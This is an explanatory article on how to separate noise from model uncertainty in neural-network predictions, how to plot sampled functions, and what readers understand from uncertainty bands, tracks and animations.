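A simulation uses a model's output as the input for its next step, so errors can accumulate. The noise is drawn afresh at each step, but any error in the model's weights stays the same throughout. Suppose again that the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the model error 0.3, and that the errors simply add up over 100 steps.

Suppose a forecast adds up 100 steps, each with noise of standard deviation 1 and model error of standard deviation 0.3. Independent noise partly cancels, so its standard deviation grows to √100 × 1 = 10. If the model error is the same at every step, its standard deviation grows to 100 × 0.3 = 30. The total standard deviation is √(10² + 30²), or 31.6. Someone who saw only the one-step band of 1.04 and treated all of it as independent noise would expect √100 × 1.04 = 10.4. The model error makes up 8 per cent of the variance at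 one step, exceeds the noise from the twelfth step, and makes up 90 per cent after 100 steps.

Errors in real systems can grow or shrink over time instead of simply adding up. According to Sale and colleagues, a small parameter error can grow exponentially in a chaotic system. Simulations of a damped pendulum with different amounts of friction first move apart, but all of them end at rest.

Mansfield and Christensen (2026), in *Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty quantification in weather and climate models*, compared the two kinds of uncertainty in a toy model of the atmosphere. The model has eight large-scale variables arranged in a circle, each linked to 32 fast, small-scale ones. A Bayesian neural network with about 500 parameters replaced the small-scale variables and gave a noisy estimate of their effect for each large-scale state. In single predictions, epistemic uncertainty was only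 a small part of the total.

On the time scale of a weather forecast, epistemic uncertainty was small enough to ignore. Simulations with both epistemic uncertainty and aleatoric noise spread out almost exactly as much as simulations with the noise alone. Drawing new weights during a simulation also had little effect on long runs, probably because the errors averaged out.

For long runs, Mansfield and Christensen therefore drew the weights once per simulation and kept them fixed. They measured the share of time the atmosphere spent in a pattern with one wave around the circle instead of two. When only the noise varied, the spread in this share narrowed as the simulations lengthened from about three simulated years to 14, but the share was too low in most of them. When the fixed weights differed between simulations, the spread stayed wide and included the true value. Some of these simulations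 stayed in one pattern for unrealistically long periods, and adding noise helped them switch.

The fixed errors could also be reduced. Mansfield and Christensen kept the six simulations with different weights that best matched the truth after three years. After 14 years, these six simulations had a much smaller spread, centred on the true value. The same weights made no consistent difference to the overall distribution of the eight variables, so the effect depends on what the user wants to predict. They have not yet tested it in a full climate model.

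### When total uncertainty is enough

The best defence of the band is that someone making one decision about one outcome doesn't need to know where the uncertainty comes from. To find the expected loss of an action, we average its loss over each model's predicted outcomes and then over the models. Because the loss depends on the action and the outcome, not on which model is right, we can instead average the models' distributions first and get the same answer from the total predictive distribution alone. The trader deciding whether to cover a stall needed only the overall 21 per cent chance of rain.

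Wen and colleagues prove a version of this for approximate predictions. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the ideal predictive distribution to the approximate one is d, measured with natural logarithms. The action chosen using the approximation then earns, on average, at most √(2d) less than the best action. If the divergence is 0.005, the average loss is at most 0.1. For a decision about one outcome, the result requires only that the predictive distribution for a single input be accurate.

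This argument supports using the whole predictive distribution, but a band shows only part of it. In the example where half the models predict +1 and half predict −1, suppose a player wins by naming a number within 0.3 of the outcome. Naming 0, the centre of the band, almost never wins, while naming +1 wins about half the time. The full distribution would show this, but its mean and standard deviation do not.

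The defence also fails when one decision depends on several outcomes. Wen and colleagues describe a service that recommends two of four films to a viewer who is equally likely to have either of two tastes. Two of the films each have a 62 per cent chance of pleasing the viewer. The other two each have only a 50 per cent chance, but one suits the first taste almost perfectly and the other suits the second. Recommending the first pair leaves about a 13 per cent chance that the viewer likes neither film, while recommending the second almost guarantees that the viewer likes one.

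Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that decisions that can wait for more information are another exception. Sale and colleagues add the example of controlling a machine, where an action can also be an experiment that shows how the machine works.

A forecaster who keeps receiving new data needs more than the total uncertainty, even if judged on one prediction at a time. After one toss lands heads, the forecast chance of heads on the next toss should stay at 50 per cent for the fair coin but rise to 100 per cent for the coin that is either two-headed or two-tailed. A forecaster who has stored only "50 per cent" can't tell which update to make. Wen and colleagues prove a general version of this result for programs that update from each new example without keeping the old ones. To predict well one step at a time, such a program must retain nearly all the information in its data about future outcomes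 taken together.

### Separate bands

Drawing one band for noise and another for model variation shows how much each contributes. In the first example, the reader would see a standard deviation of 1 for noise and 0.3 for model variation, and know that more data could remove only the model variation.

The two bands need a common centre, because stacking them distorts their sizes. If the inner band shows the model variation and the outer edge marks the total, the strip between them is 1.044 − 0.3 = 0.744 wide, although the noise is 1. If the inner band shows the noise instead, the strip for the model variation is only 0.044 wide rather than 0.3. Stacking the full widths puts the outer edge at 1.3, which repeats the mistake of adding standard deviations.

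Separate bands don't show how the models' predictions are distributed. If half the models predict +1 and half predict −1, a model band of one standard deviation either side of the mean runs from −1 to 1 and is centred on 0, a value none of them predicts.

They also don't show how errors at different inputs are related. The constant functions and the waves have the same model band, even without any noise. Suppose we scale both down to a standard deviation of 0.3 and add up the model error over 100 inputs spaced evenly around one full cycle. The sum has a standard deviation of 30 for the constant functions but is zero for every wave, because the positive and negative halves cancel. A plot of a few individual functions would show the difference, with flat lines in one case and waves in the other.

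## How to draw and read samples from the model distribution

Plotting individual functions takes five steps:

1. Choose a grid of inputs that covers the training data and any range where someone will need predictions.
2. Draw one network, which means one set of weights, one dropout mask or one ensemble member.
3. Evaluate that same network at every input on the grid.
4. Plot its predicted mean as a thin line, without adding noise.
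5. Go back to step 2 with another network, and plot the training data once underneath.

The grid points have to be closer together than the bends in the functions. A wave that repeats every 6 units looks flat if the grid points are 6 units apart.

### One mask for the whole line

Step 3 is easy to get wrong with dropout because standard deep-learning software draws a new mask for every input. In PyTorch, for example, each item in a batch gets its own mask, as a user explains in the forum thread *Monte Carlo dropout and independent dropout masks within mini batches?* If the same input appears twice in a batch, it can get two different predictions. A function has only one value for each input, so the line through the batch's predictions is not a function.

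Suppose a network has two equally likely masks, and it predicts +1 everywhere with one and −1 everywhere with the other. Holding each mask fixed across inputs gives two flat lines. Drawing a new mask at each input gives a line that jumps between +1 and −1, and the chance of it staying at one level over 20 inputs is about 1 in 500,000. Both methods give a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 at every input, so a band would look the same for both.

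A dropout tutorial from the software company Posit draws random numbers in the shape of the whole input batch, which has the same effect. This causes no problem because the tutorial needs only the variance at each input.

BatchBALD is a method that chooses a group of examples to label together. Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal (2019), in *BatchBALD*, explain that the dropout masks must stay the same across inputs to capture how predictions at different inputs depend on each other. If a collection contains two near-copies of a handwritten digit, for example, labelling one makes the other almost redundant, but with fresh masks for each input the two predictions would look unrelated. *Custom consistent dropout modules* documents code for BatchBALD that draws a set of masks and keeps them for every input until the user resets them. BatchBALD reached 95 per cent accuracy on handwritten digits after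 a median of 200 labels, compared with 250 when the digits were scored separately. *Active Learning in CNNs via Expected Improvement Maximization* (2020) also reuses the same masks for all inputs to estimate correlations between predictions.

### A hundred straight lines

Keydana's 2019 tutorial, also published by Posit, shows the whole procedure on simulated data. It uses TensorFlow Probability, a software library for models that output distributions. The data come from an example by Sountsov, Suter and colleagues (2019), in *Regression with Probabilistic Layers in TensorFlow Probability*, with a wider range of inputs. There are 150 points with inputs x between −40 and 60, and the average outcome is:

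5 + x/8 + (x/8) sin x

This is a rising line plus a wave that grows with distance from zero. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.75 at the left end and 3.75 at the right.

Keydana first fits a small network that outputs a mean and a standard deviation, and draws a band of two standard deviations around the mean. The band is wide at both ends, where the data fan out. Keydana calls the band "pretty reasonable", and it does describe where the points lie, but much of its width comes from the mean's failure to follow the wave rather than from noise. The network has eight hidden units, so its mean can bend at most eight times, while the wave turns more than thirty times. Around a smooth mean, the points at the left end scatter with a standard deviation of about 3.6, almost five times the true noise.

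The next model is a single layer whose slope and intercept each follow a bell curve, fitted by variational inference. The noise has a fixed standard deviation of 1. Each call to the model draws one slope and one intercept and applies them to all the test inputs, so 100 calls give 100 straight lines. Keydana plots these as thin coloured lines and their average as a thick one. The lines show the range of slopes and levels in the fitted distribution, but not how far the outcomes scatter around them.

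The last model also learns the noise. Each draw has its own line and standard deviation, and Keydana shades a grey ribbon two standard deviations above and below each line. Each ribbon has an opacity of 5 per cent. Where all hundred overlap, the combined opacity is 99 per cent, and where only half overlap it is still 92 per cent. The grey area therefore looks much like one summed band, and only the coloured lines on top distinguish the draws. For a later plot of real data, Keydana lowers the opacity of each ribbon to 1 per cent, which reduces the combined opacities to 63 and 39 per cent.

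Sountsov and colleagues observe that outcomes in this combined model become more variable towards both ends of the input range, although noise modelled as a single linear function can only increase in one direction. The notebook for their example on the TensorFlow website uses inputs from −20 to 60 and prints the fitted weights, which we can use to calculate where the variability comes from.

| Input | Noise around the average line | Spread of the lines | Total standard deviation |
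|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | 0.47 | 1.10 | 1.19 |
| 0 | 0.71 | 0.17 | 0.73 |
| 60 | 1.86 | 3.26 | 3.75 |

The estimated noise is lowest at −20, and the total rises there only because the lines spread apart. Someone who saw only the total could easily conclude that measurements are noisier at −20 than at 0.

### What changes the spread of the lines

Keydana found that the spread depended heavily on how long the model trained. The lines were close together after 1,000 passes through the data, but after only 100 they spread so widely that some sloped downwards, although the data clearly rise. Lowering the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.001 and keeping the 1,000 passes produced a spread much like that from 100 passes. This is expected because the optimiser's step size is roughly proportional to the learning rate, so ten times as many steps of a tenth of the size cover about the same distance.

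Under the model's assumptions, the sampled lines should narrow further with longer training, although the tutorial describes the narrowing as a loss of uncertainty from training "too long". Each bell curve starts with a standard deviation of 1 and shrinks during training. For 150 points and a noise standard deviation of 1, the loss is lowest when the slope's standard deviation is about 0.003. The weights in the notebook imply 0.028 after 1,000 passes, so the lines were still about ten times too spread out by the method's own criterion.

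One of those assumptions is wrong, because the points scatter around the line by more than 3 on average, not the assumed 1. Correcting this would raise the slope's standard deviation to roughly 0.01, still less than the plot shows.

The weight on the prior also matters. With an averaged loss, the penalty for moving away from the prior should be weighted by one divided by the number of training points. Keydana also tried a weight of 1, but the tutorial shows the result only as a picture and warns against generalising from it. The effect at the end of training can still be calculated. A weight of 1 makes the 150 points count as one, so the slope's standard deviation rises from about 0.003 to 0.033, roughly twelvefold.

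A user who sees a wide fan should therefore train for longer and plot again. If the fan narrows, part of its original width came from the optimiser rather than from a shortage of data.

### What to look for

Once the spread has settled, the lines are usually farthest apart where the data don't determine the relation, such as in a gap between measurements or beyond the last one. How the lines differ there suggests what to measure next.

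Parallel lines differ in level, and one precise measurement anywhere would be enough to distinguish them. Lines that cross near the middle of the data differ in slope, so their spread grows in proportion to the distance from the crossing. A measurement far from the crossing would be the most useful for determining the slope, since the lines all have the same value at the crossing itself. If the lines agree at the data points but bend differently in between, they differ in shape, and it may take several measurements between those points to distinguish them.

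The lines may also fall into groups, in which case their average runs through a region with no lines. A new measurement best distinguishes the groups where they are furthest apart relative to the noise. If two groups are 2 units apart and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, assigning one new outcome to the nearer group is wrong about 2 per cent of the time. With a noise standard deviation of 2, the error rate is 31 per cent, so one measurement would do little to tell the groups apart.

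It helps to follow individual lines across the whole plot. If the functions form a high group and a low group at both ends, those that start high on the left may stay high or cross over to the low group. Giving each function its own colour shows which happens.

### How many functions to draw

If a group holds 20 per cent of the probability, five independent draws will miss it about 33 per cent of the time (0.8⁵), and twenty draws will miss it about 1 per cent of the time. But a single line doesn't look like a group, and twenty draws include fewer than two of its members about 7 per cent of the time.

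| Probability held by the group | Missed by 5 draws | Missed by 20 draws | Draws needed to find it 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 33% | 1% | 14 |
| 5% | 77% | 36% | 59 |
| 1% | 95% | 82% | 299 |

Twenty draws are enough to find a large group but too few to estimate its share precisely. If the true share is 20 per cent, the estimate has a standard error of 9 percentage points with twenty draws and 4 with a hundred. If the predictions at one input are normally distributed, an estimate of their spread is typically off by about 35 per cent with five draws, 16 per cent with twenty and 7 per cent with a hundred.

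The outermost lines are a poor guide to the spread because they move apart as the number of draws grows. For a bell curve, the distance between the highest and lowest draws averages 2.3 standard deviations with five draws and 5.0 with a hundred. Two plots of the same model distribution can therefore look very different if they have different numbers of lines.

The benchmark in *probly* (2026), a software library for uncertainty estimation, uses 100 dropout passes for each input. The TensorFlow notebook averages over 100 calls but plots only 25 of the lines, or 15 in the combined version. Plotting a subset is sensible, since a hundred lines can merge into a solid shape, as long as the subset is chosen at random.

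These calculations assume independent draws from the model distribution. Neighbouring samples from a Markov chain are often similar, so a hundred of them may provide only as much information as far fewer independent draws. In a deep ensemble, a group's share is the fraction of training runs that end in that group, which need not match the group's posterior probability.

### Classes

A sampled classifier returns class probabilities instead of a mean. With two classes and one input variable, each network gives a curve showing the probability of the first class at each input. Suppose half the curves jump from 0 to 1 at an input of 4 and the other half jump at 6. Between 4 and 6, the average probability is one half, just as it would be if every network predicted one half there. Plotting the individual curves distinguishes the two cases, because the curves are split between 0 and 1 in the first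 and all lie at one half in the second. With two input variables, each network's boundary between the classes can be plotted as a line, and the lines spread apart where the networks disagree.

Photographs have no natural horizontal axis, so one option is a table with a row for each network and a column for each photograph, showing the predicted class and its probability. Each row shows which photographs the same network gets wrong together.

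Another option is to compare whole networks. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, calculated the fraction of test photographs on which each pair of networks predicted different classes, and showed the results as a grid of coloured squares. For some comparisons they divided this fraction by one network's error rate, because less accurate networks can disagree on more photographs. A network with a 10 per cent error rate that differs from another on 6 per cent of photographs scores 0.6.

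They also joined each network's class probabilities for a set of photographs into one list and plotted each list as a point on a flat map using t-SNE, which places similar lists close together. Networks from the same training run formed a cluster, apart from those from other runs. Distances between clusters on a t-SNE map are unreliable, so the table of disagreements is the better evidence of how much the networks differ.

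### Whole images

When the output is an image, each sample is a complete image. Suppose half the networks mark the same 100 pixels as tumour and the other half mark none. The average map gives each of those pixels a probability of one half, so the expected area is 50 pixels, which no network predicts. The standard deviation of the area across the networks is 50 pixels, but calculating it from the average map as if the pixels were independent gives 5.

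Calculations based on the image should therefore use each sample separately and combine the results afterwards. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) describes this for networks that replace engineering simulations, where each dropout pass gives a complete field of values. Suppose a part overheats at one of two points. Half the networks predict 100 degrees at the first point and 20 at the second, and the other half predict the reverse. The average field shows 60 degrees at both points, although every sample has a peak of 100.

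Some segmentation networks can each produce many outlines for the same image, because they model the disagreement among the specialists who drew the training outlines. The variation among one network's outlines represents noise, not differences between models. In one dataset that Christensen and colleagues used, the specialists often disagreed about whether a lung nodule was present at all, so a single network may correctly produce both a full outline and an empty one.

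For most of their model combinations, they drew ten outlines from each of ten networks. A grid with one row per network separates the two sources of uncertainty, because differences within a row are noise and differences between the rows' averages are model variation. Their networks mostly predicted the same average, so the rows would have looked much alike.

An ordinary segmentation network outputs only a separate probability for each pixel. Drawing each pixel's class independently would produce speckle, so it is more sensible to show each network's probability map as a sample.

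### Many inputs

With several input variables, a line plot can show only a slice. The user varies one input, holds the others fixed and evaluates every sampled network along that path. In *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019) took a diagonal slice through two clusters of data to see how the model behaved in the gap between them.

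A slice depends on the values at which the other inputs are fixed, so one slice is rarely enough. A slice can also pass through combinations of inputs that never occur. If air temperature and humidity vary together in the data, a slice that changes only the temperature soon moves away from the data, and the sampled functions may spread apart for that reason alone. Marking the nearby training points on the slice shows where this happens.

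Keydana's tutorial plots its real data differently. The data record the hourly output of a power plant, along with temperature, pressure, humidity and exhaust vacuum. To plot a model that uses all four inputs, the tutorial places the cases along their first principal component, the weighted sum of the inputs that varies most. The sampled lines look noisier than before, and the tutorial shows 20 of them instead of 100.

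The noise comes from projecting the inputs onto one axis. Suppose a network predicts 2u + 3v, where u is the position on the horizontal axis and v is another combination of the inputs. Three cases with u = 1 and v equal to −1, 0 and 1 have predictions of −1, 2 and 5. They share a horizontal position, so the line zigzags between them even though one smooth function produced all three. The zigzag resembles the effect of changing dropout masks, and it hides the differences between networks.

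Subtracting the average prediction from each network's prediction removes what the networks share. If one network predicts 2.1u + 3v and the average is 2u + 3v, the difference is 0.1u, which is a straight line when plotted against u. Disagreement about v would still appear as a zigzag, and only a slice along v would show it clearly.

### What the samples cannot show

When all the sampled functions share an error, the spread between them does not show it. This is the same problem as the deployment gap, which the spread also leaves out. The hundred straight lines in Keydana's plot all miss the wave, and drawing a thousand would not help. Sountsov and colleagues fitted a Gaussian process to the same kind of data, assuming only that the function was smooth, and its samples followed the wave. Near zero, where the wave is too small to see, the samples did not consistently show it. Plotting the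 training data under the lines can expose a shared error when there is one input, but rarely when there are many.

The samples also come from an approximation, which may lack the spread of the exact posterior. Foong and colleagues prove limits on this spread for networks with one hidden layer. If the weights follow independent normal distributions, the variance at a point between two others can't exceed the sum of the variances at those two, provided the line between them passes through the origin and the point is closer to the origin than both. With dropout on the hidden units, the variance can't exceed the larger of the two. For example, if the functions have a standard deviation of 0.1 at two clusters of data on opposite sides of the origin, the standard deviation in the gap is at most 0.14 with independent normal distributions and 0.1 with dropout.

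This happens because each hidden unit contributes nothing on one side of a threshold and a steadily growing amount on the other. When the output weights are independent, the variances of these contributions add. For fixed thresholds, the total variance is then a curve that bends upwards, so it can't bulge in the middle. If the weights are correlated, the contributions could cancel near the data and leave a bulge in the gap. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which allows such correlations, gave markedly more spread in the gap than near the data.

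Two hidden layers are enough in principle to remove the limit, but Foong and colleagues found that it often remained after training. In *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022), a network with three hidden layers did show substantial spread between clusters, though less than Hamiltonian Monte Carlo produced.

Samples taken around one trained network can also miss whole groups of functions. Fort and colleagues found that such samples varied less than separately trained networks, and that the gap grew with harder tasks and more powerful networks. If every line in the plot comes from one training run, a single tight bundle is weak evidence that only one explanation fits the data. An easy way to check for others is to train two or three more networks from new starting weights and add their predictions to the plot.

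Sampled lines show the uncertainty about the average outcome but leave out the noise in individual outcomes. In the notebook's version with fixed noise, the lines at an input of 0 have a standard deviation of 0.17, while the true noise there has a standard deviation of 0.94. A range extending two of the lines' standard deviations on either side of their mean would contain fewer than a third of new outcomes.

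The plot should therefore show the noise separately, as its own band or as simulated outcomes. To simulate outcomes, a user takes one sampled function and adds a random draw from its noise distribution at each input. The results should appear as dots because the noise is independent across inputs, so a line would be as jagged as one drawn with changing masks.

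## What readers understand from bands and from samples

A plot can show the model distribution correctly and still mislead readers. Researchers have tested how people read both ranges and samples, mostly using simple charts and hurricane maps.

### Judging two quantities at once

Hullman, Resnick and Adar (2015), in *Hypothetical Outcome Plots Outperform Error Bars and Violin Plots*, tested an animation that shows one draw from a distribution at a time. Each quantity appears as a short horizontal line, and all the lines move to new heights every 0.4 seconds. They recruited 288 people online and split them into three groups of 96. One group saw the animations, another saw error bars covering 95 per cent of the distribution, and the third saw violin plots, which are wider at more common values.

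The participants looked at fictitious measurements of chemicals in vials of seawater. They estimated how often a vial held more of chemical B than of chemical A, and then how often it held more of B than of either A or C. The table gives the average error in percentage points. The last column shows the error of someone who always answers 50 per cent.

| Question | Correct answer | Animation | Violin plot | Error bars | Always 50% |
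|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B above A | 59% | 11 | 37 | 38 | 9 |
| B above A | 76% | 13 | 35 | 42 | 26 |
| B above A | 96% | 9 | 45 | 54 | 46 |
| B above A, correlated | 85% | 10 | 63 | 60 | 35 |
| B above A and C | 66% | 14 | 37 | 36 | 16 |

Readers did far better with the animation than with the other displays on all five questions. But someone who always answered 50 per cent would have beaten the average error-bar reader on each one. The results were so poor that Hullman and colleagues checked their instructions and records for mistakes, and found none. They suspect that many people didn't know how to answer, or answered an easier question, such as how far apart the two averages were. The animation's advantage may therefore be smaller for readers who understand the questions.

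Part of the gap on the correlated question comes from the error bars rather than the readers, because separate bars can't show that A and B rose and fell together. Someone who read the bars perfectly but assumed independence would have answered 59 per cent, 26 points too low. The animation can show the correlation because each frame takes A and B from the same vial, just as a function sample takes its predictions at two inputs from the same network.

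Readers usually judged a single quantity about as accurately with the animation as with violin plots or error bars. The animation was worst for estimating the average of widely scattered values. When the standard deviation was 17 units, the average error was 9.6 units with the animation, 4.2 with violin plots and 2.1 with error bars, which mark the average with a line.

An animation also shows only a finite number of draws. The median participant watched 89 frames per question. If the correct answer is 66 per cent, someone who counts 89 frames perfectly will still be off by about 4 points on average. The actual error on that question was 14 points, so most of the error came from how people combined the frames.

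Perceptual Edge's *HOPs, Skips, and Jumps to Silly Visualizations* dismisses the experiment as naive about how people use charts, arguing that an analyst who needs to know how often B exceeds A can calculate it. Hullman and colleagues acknowledge that a chart of the difference B − A would have made the question easier, but they wanted a display that also helps with questions its designer didn't anticipate. They did not test a static plot of individual draws, which is closer to how function samples are usually plotted.

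A later study, *Hypothetical Outcome Plots Help Untrained Observers Judge Trends in Ambiguous Data* (Kale, Nguyen and colleagues, 2019), did include static samples. Its two experiments compared error bars, animated bars, static sets of lines and animated lines. The animations helped untrained people judge trends. Hullman was a co-author and the task was different, so the study extends the earlier result but does not independently replicate it.

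### Reading a cone as a growing storm

The US National Hurricane Center publishes its forecasts as a cone on a map. The storm's centre has about a two-thirds chance of staying inside the cone, which widens because forecasts become less accurate further ahead. *Effective Visualizations of the Uncertainty in Hurricane Forecasts* (Liu, 2017) used forecast errors of 186 km at one day and 347 km at two. The cone therefore almost doubles in width between those times, even if the storm stays the same size.

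Ruginski and co-workers (2016) compared five displays: three versions of the cone, a single line for the expected track, and a set of possible tracks. Participants estimated the damage to an oil rig one or two days into the forecast, and 198 of them also answered a questionnaire. According to Liu, between 69 and 81 per cent of those who saw a cone said that the storm was growing, compared with 31 per cent for the set of tracks and 5 per cent for the single line. The single line caused the least confusion about size, but it showed no uncertainty.

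At one day, the damage estimates differed little between displays. At two days, people who saw the set of tracks gave much lower estimates for the centre of the forecast than people who saw a cone, and their estimates fell more gradually with distance from the centre.

Readers could take "damage" to mean a larger storm or a stronger one, so Padilla, Ruginski and Creem-Regehr (2017), in *Effects of ensemble and summary displays on interpretations of geospatial uncertainty data*, asked about size and wind speed separately. They analysed answers from 179 students, who each saw either a cone or a set of tracks. The students learned the storm's starting size or wind speed. Assuming the storm hit a particular oil rig, they then chose its later size or wind speed from a nine-step scale.

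At the centre of the forecast, students who saw the cone judged the storm to be about a fifth wider than students who saw the tracks did. The difference was 0.69 of a step on a scale where each circle was 30 per cent larger than the one before. In a later questionnaire, 70 per cent of the cone group said that the display showed the storm growing, compared with 39 per cent of the track group.

The tracks caused a different mistake about wind speed. Students expected weaker winds further from the centre, where the tracks were sparser. Their estimates fell by about 0.4 of a step per 100 km with the tracks and 0.2 with the cone. Padilla and colleagues take the steeper fall as a sign that students noticed how the tracks spread out. But the students had to assume that the storm hit the rig, so their estimates should not have changed with distance. They seem to have thought that where a hit was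 less likely, it would also be weaker.

Many students also missed the main message of both displays. Only 53 per cent of the track group and 39 per cent of the cone group agreed that the forecasters became less certain about the path over time. The difference between the groups was barely statistically significant.

PreventionWeb credits the cone with doing much to solve the "skinny line" problem, in which people focus on the line marking the expected track and overlook the danger on either side. The hurricane centre still uses the cone and has added warnings for inland areas to the map. But people just outside the cone may feel safe, even though about a third of storm centres leave it.

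### Overrating the danger on a sampled track

A set of tracks has no outer edge, but each track visibly passes over particular locations. In their second experiment, Padilla and colleagues tested whether a track passing over a location makes that location look more dangerous. They showed 43 students a set of tracks and two oil rigs about 100 km apart, and asked which rig would suffer more damage. One rig was always closer to the centre of the forecast, where the storm was more likely to pass, and one of the two always lay on a track.

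Students chose the farther rig in 304 of 688 trials when it lay on a track, but in only 12 of 688 when the closer rig did. The tracks were only a sample of the possible paths, so another sample from the same forecast could have put a track over the other rig, or over neither.

Padilla and colleagues repeated the experiment with 35 students who could also answer that both rigs would suffer equal damage. Students gave that answer in about a fifth of the trials. In the rest, they chose the farther rig in 238 of 420 trials when it lay on a track and in 1 of 481 when it did not. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that the effect would be weaker for questions about a whole area, such as a county, because people would have to consider several tracks together.

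Readers of a plot of function samples would make the same mistake if they worried about a limit because one line crosses it. If 1 of 20 independent samples exceeds the limit at some input, the best estimate of the probability is 5 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 25 per cent. The share calculated from thousands of samples is a much better estimate.

### Thinning out a crowded plot

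A plot can show many lines without filling up if old ones fade out as new ones appear. Cox and co-workers did this for hurricane tracks and asked people to estimate the chance of a strike in each of eight directions. Liu reports that people's estimates were similar to those made with the cone, but that they better understood that the storm could go outside the usual range. Padilla and colleagues suggest that fading might also make any one track less conspicuous, but point out that animation often doesn't help people learn from diagrams.

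Another option is to choose a small set of tracks that represents the whole ensemble. This also avoids a problem that Liu, Boone and colleagues (2017) describe in *Uncertainty Visualization by Representative Sampling from Prediction Ensembles*: a summary shape that shows uncertainty by its spread takes up more of the map as the uncertainty grows. Liu's thesis selects tracks in these steps:

1. Find the median track, which has half the predicted positions on each side.
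2. Find the median track of each half.
3. Keep dividing until there are enough tracks.

Three rounds give 7 tracks, four give 15 and six give 63. With 15 tracks, a sixteenth of the positions lie beyond the outermost track on each side, so the set covers about 87.5 per cent of the spread. Tracks chosen this way are evenly spaced in probability, whereas random samples can bunch together.

The method divides up positions rather than whole tracks, so it doesn't suit every use of function samples. It would give the same flat lines for the constant functions and the waves that had identical bands. Choosing among the sampled functions themselves would show how predictions at different inputs are related.

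Liu tested the selected tracks on 56 people and reported preliminary results. Participants rated the likely damage to an oil rig on a scale from 1 to 7. Their ratings fell less steeply with distance from the centre when they saw 63 tracks than when they saw 7, while 15 tracks made no significant difference. Participants were less confident with 7 tracks than with 15 or 63. When Liu added the storm's size and strength to the 15 tracks, ratings at the centre fell by about one point and changed less with distance.

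Liu takes the flatter ratings to mean that participants saw the tracks as a spread of possible paths, not as a storm that was strongest in the middle. But there was no correct rating to compare them with, so they could also mean that participants underestimated how much more likely a hit was near the centre. Liu, Padilla and colleagues (2019) later published work on this approach in *Visualizing Uncertain Tropical Cyclone Predictions using Representative Samples*.

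Functional boxplots summarise a set of curves by ranking each curve as a whole. A common ranking uses band depth, which is the share of pairs of other curves that the curve stays between at every input. The plot shows the deepest curve as the median and shades the region that the deepest half of the curves spans.

Suppose five flat lines lie at heights 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a wave swings between 1.5 and 4.5. The line at 3 stays between 4 of the 10 pairs of other curves, so its depth is 0.4. The lines at 2 and 4 have a depth of 0.3. The wave fits only between the lines at 1 and 5, so its depth is 0.1. Its unusual shape lowers its rank, even though it stays within the range of the other curves at every input. The deepest half consists of the lines at 2, 3 and 4, so the shaded region runs from 2 to 4.

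In 2014, Mirzargar, Whitaker and Kirby extended the idea to curves such as storm tracks, which can turn back on themselves. *Ensemble Visualization With Variational Autoencoder* (2025) cites their curve boxplot and the contour boxplot, a version for outlines.

These boxplots still use a shaded region, so they can hide separate groups. If the functions are nearly flat lines, half close to +1 and half close to −1, the deepest are the lowest lines of the upper group and the highest lines of the lower group. The shaded region then fills the empty space between the groups, as a summed band would.

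### From weather maps to neural networks

The participants in these experiments were students and online workers with little or no training in reading the displays. Only 3 per cent of the students in Padilla's first experiment had experienced a hurricane. Someone who builds or audits a network usually knows what each line represents and can draw more samples or calculate a probability directly. But Hullman and colleagues cite research in which experts also drew wrong conclusions from error bars.

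The finding about correlated quantities is the most likely to apply to networks, because separate ranges leave out the correlation no matter who reads them. But the experiment used two or three moving lines, and a plot of twenty functions over a hundred inputs is much harder to follow.

Mistaking the cone for the storm's size is more specific to maps, where width normally represents a physical distance. The closest mistake on a plot of network predictions would be to take a widening band to mean noisier data when it widens because the networks disagree. None of these experiments asked people to tell noise from model uncertainty, so they can't show whether function samples prevent that mistake.

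The bias towards a location on a track could well affect auditors, who often have to check one case against one limit. Their training might reduce this bias, but the hurricane experiments can't show by how much.

Each frame of the seawater animation showed one measured vial, whereas a function sample shows a possible average with the noise left out. Hullman and colleagues were unsure whether a general audience could understand draws of an average. Readers who see only the uncertainty about an average tend to underestimate how much individual outcomes vary, which is another reason to plot the noise separately.

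*A Gentle Introduction to Creating and Evaluating Uncertainty Estimates with Neural Networks* (Haynes, Lagerquist and colleagues, 2022) shows neural-network predictions of dewpoint at different heights in the atmosphere, with 95 per cent intervals. It describes the "proper use and interpretation" of such estimates as harder than producing them. Its tests compare the intervals with weather observations but do not measure what forecasters understand from them.

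*A General Approach to Visualizing Uncertainty in Statistical Graphics* (2025) still draws on the older experiments, citing the seawater study, its follow-up and both papers on representative hurricane samples. A more direct test for networks would give auditors simulated predictions for which the researchers know the true noise and model uncertainty. Some auditors would see a summed band, some separate bands, and others function samples with the noise plotted separately. Each would then decide where to collect more data, and the researchers could measure how much those data improved the predictions.
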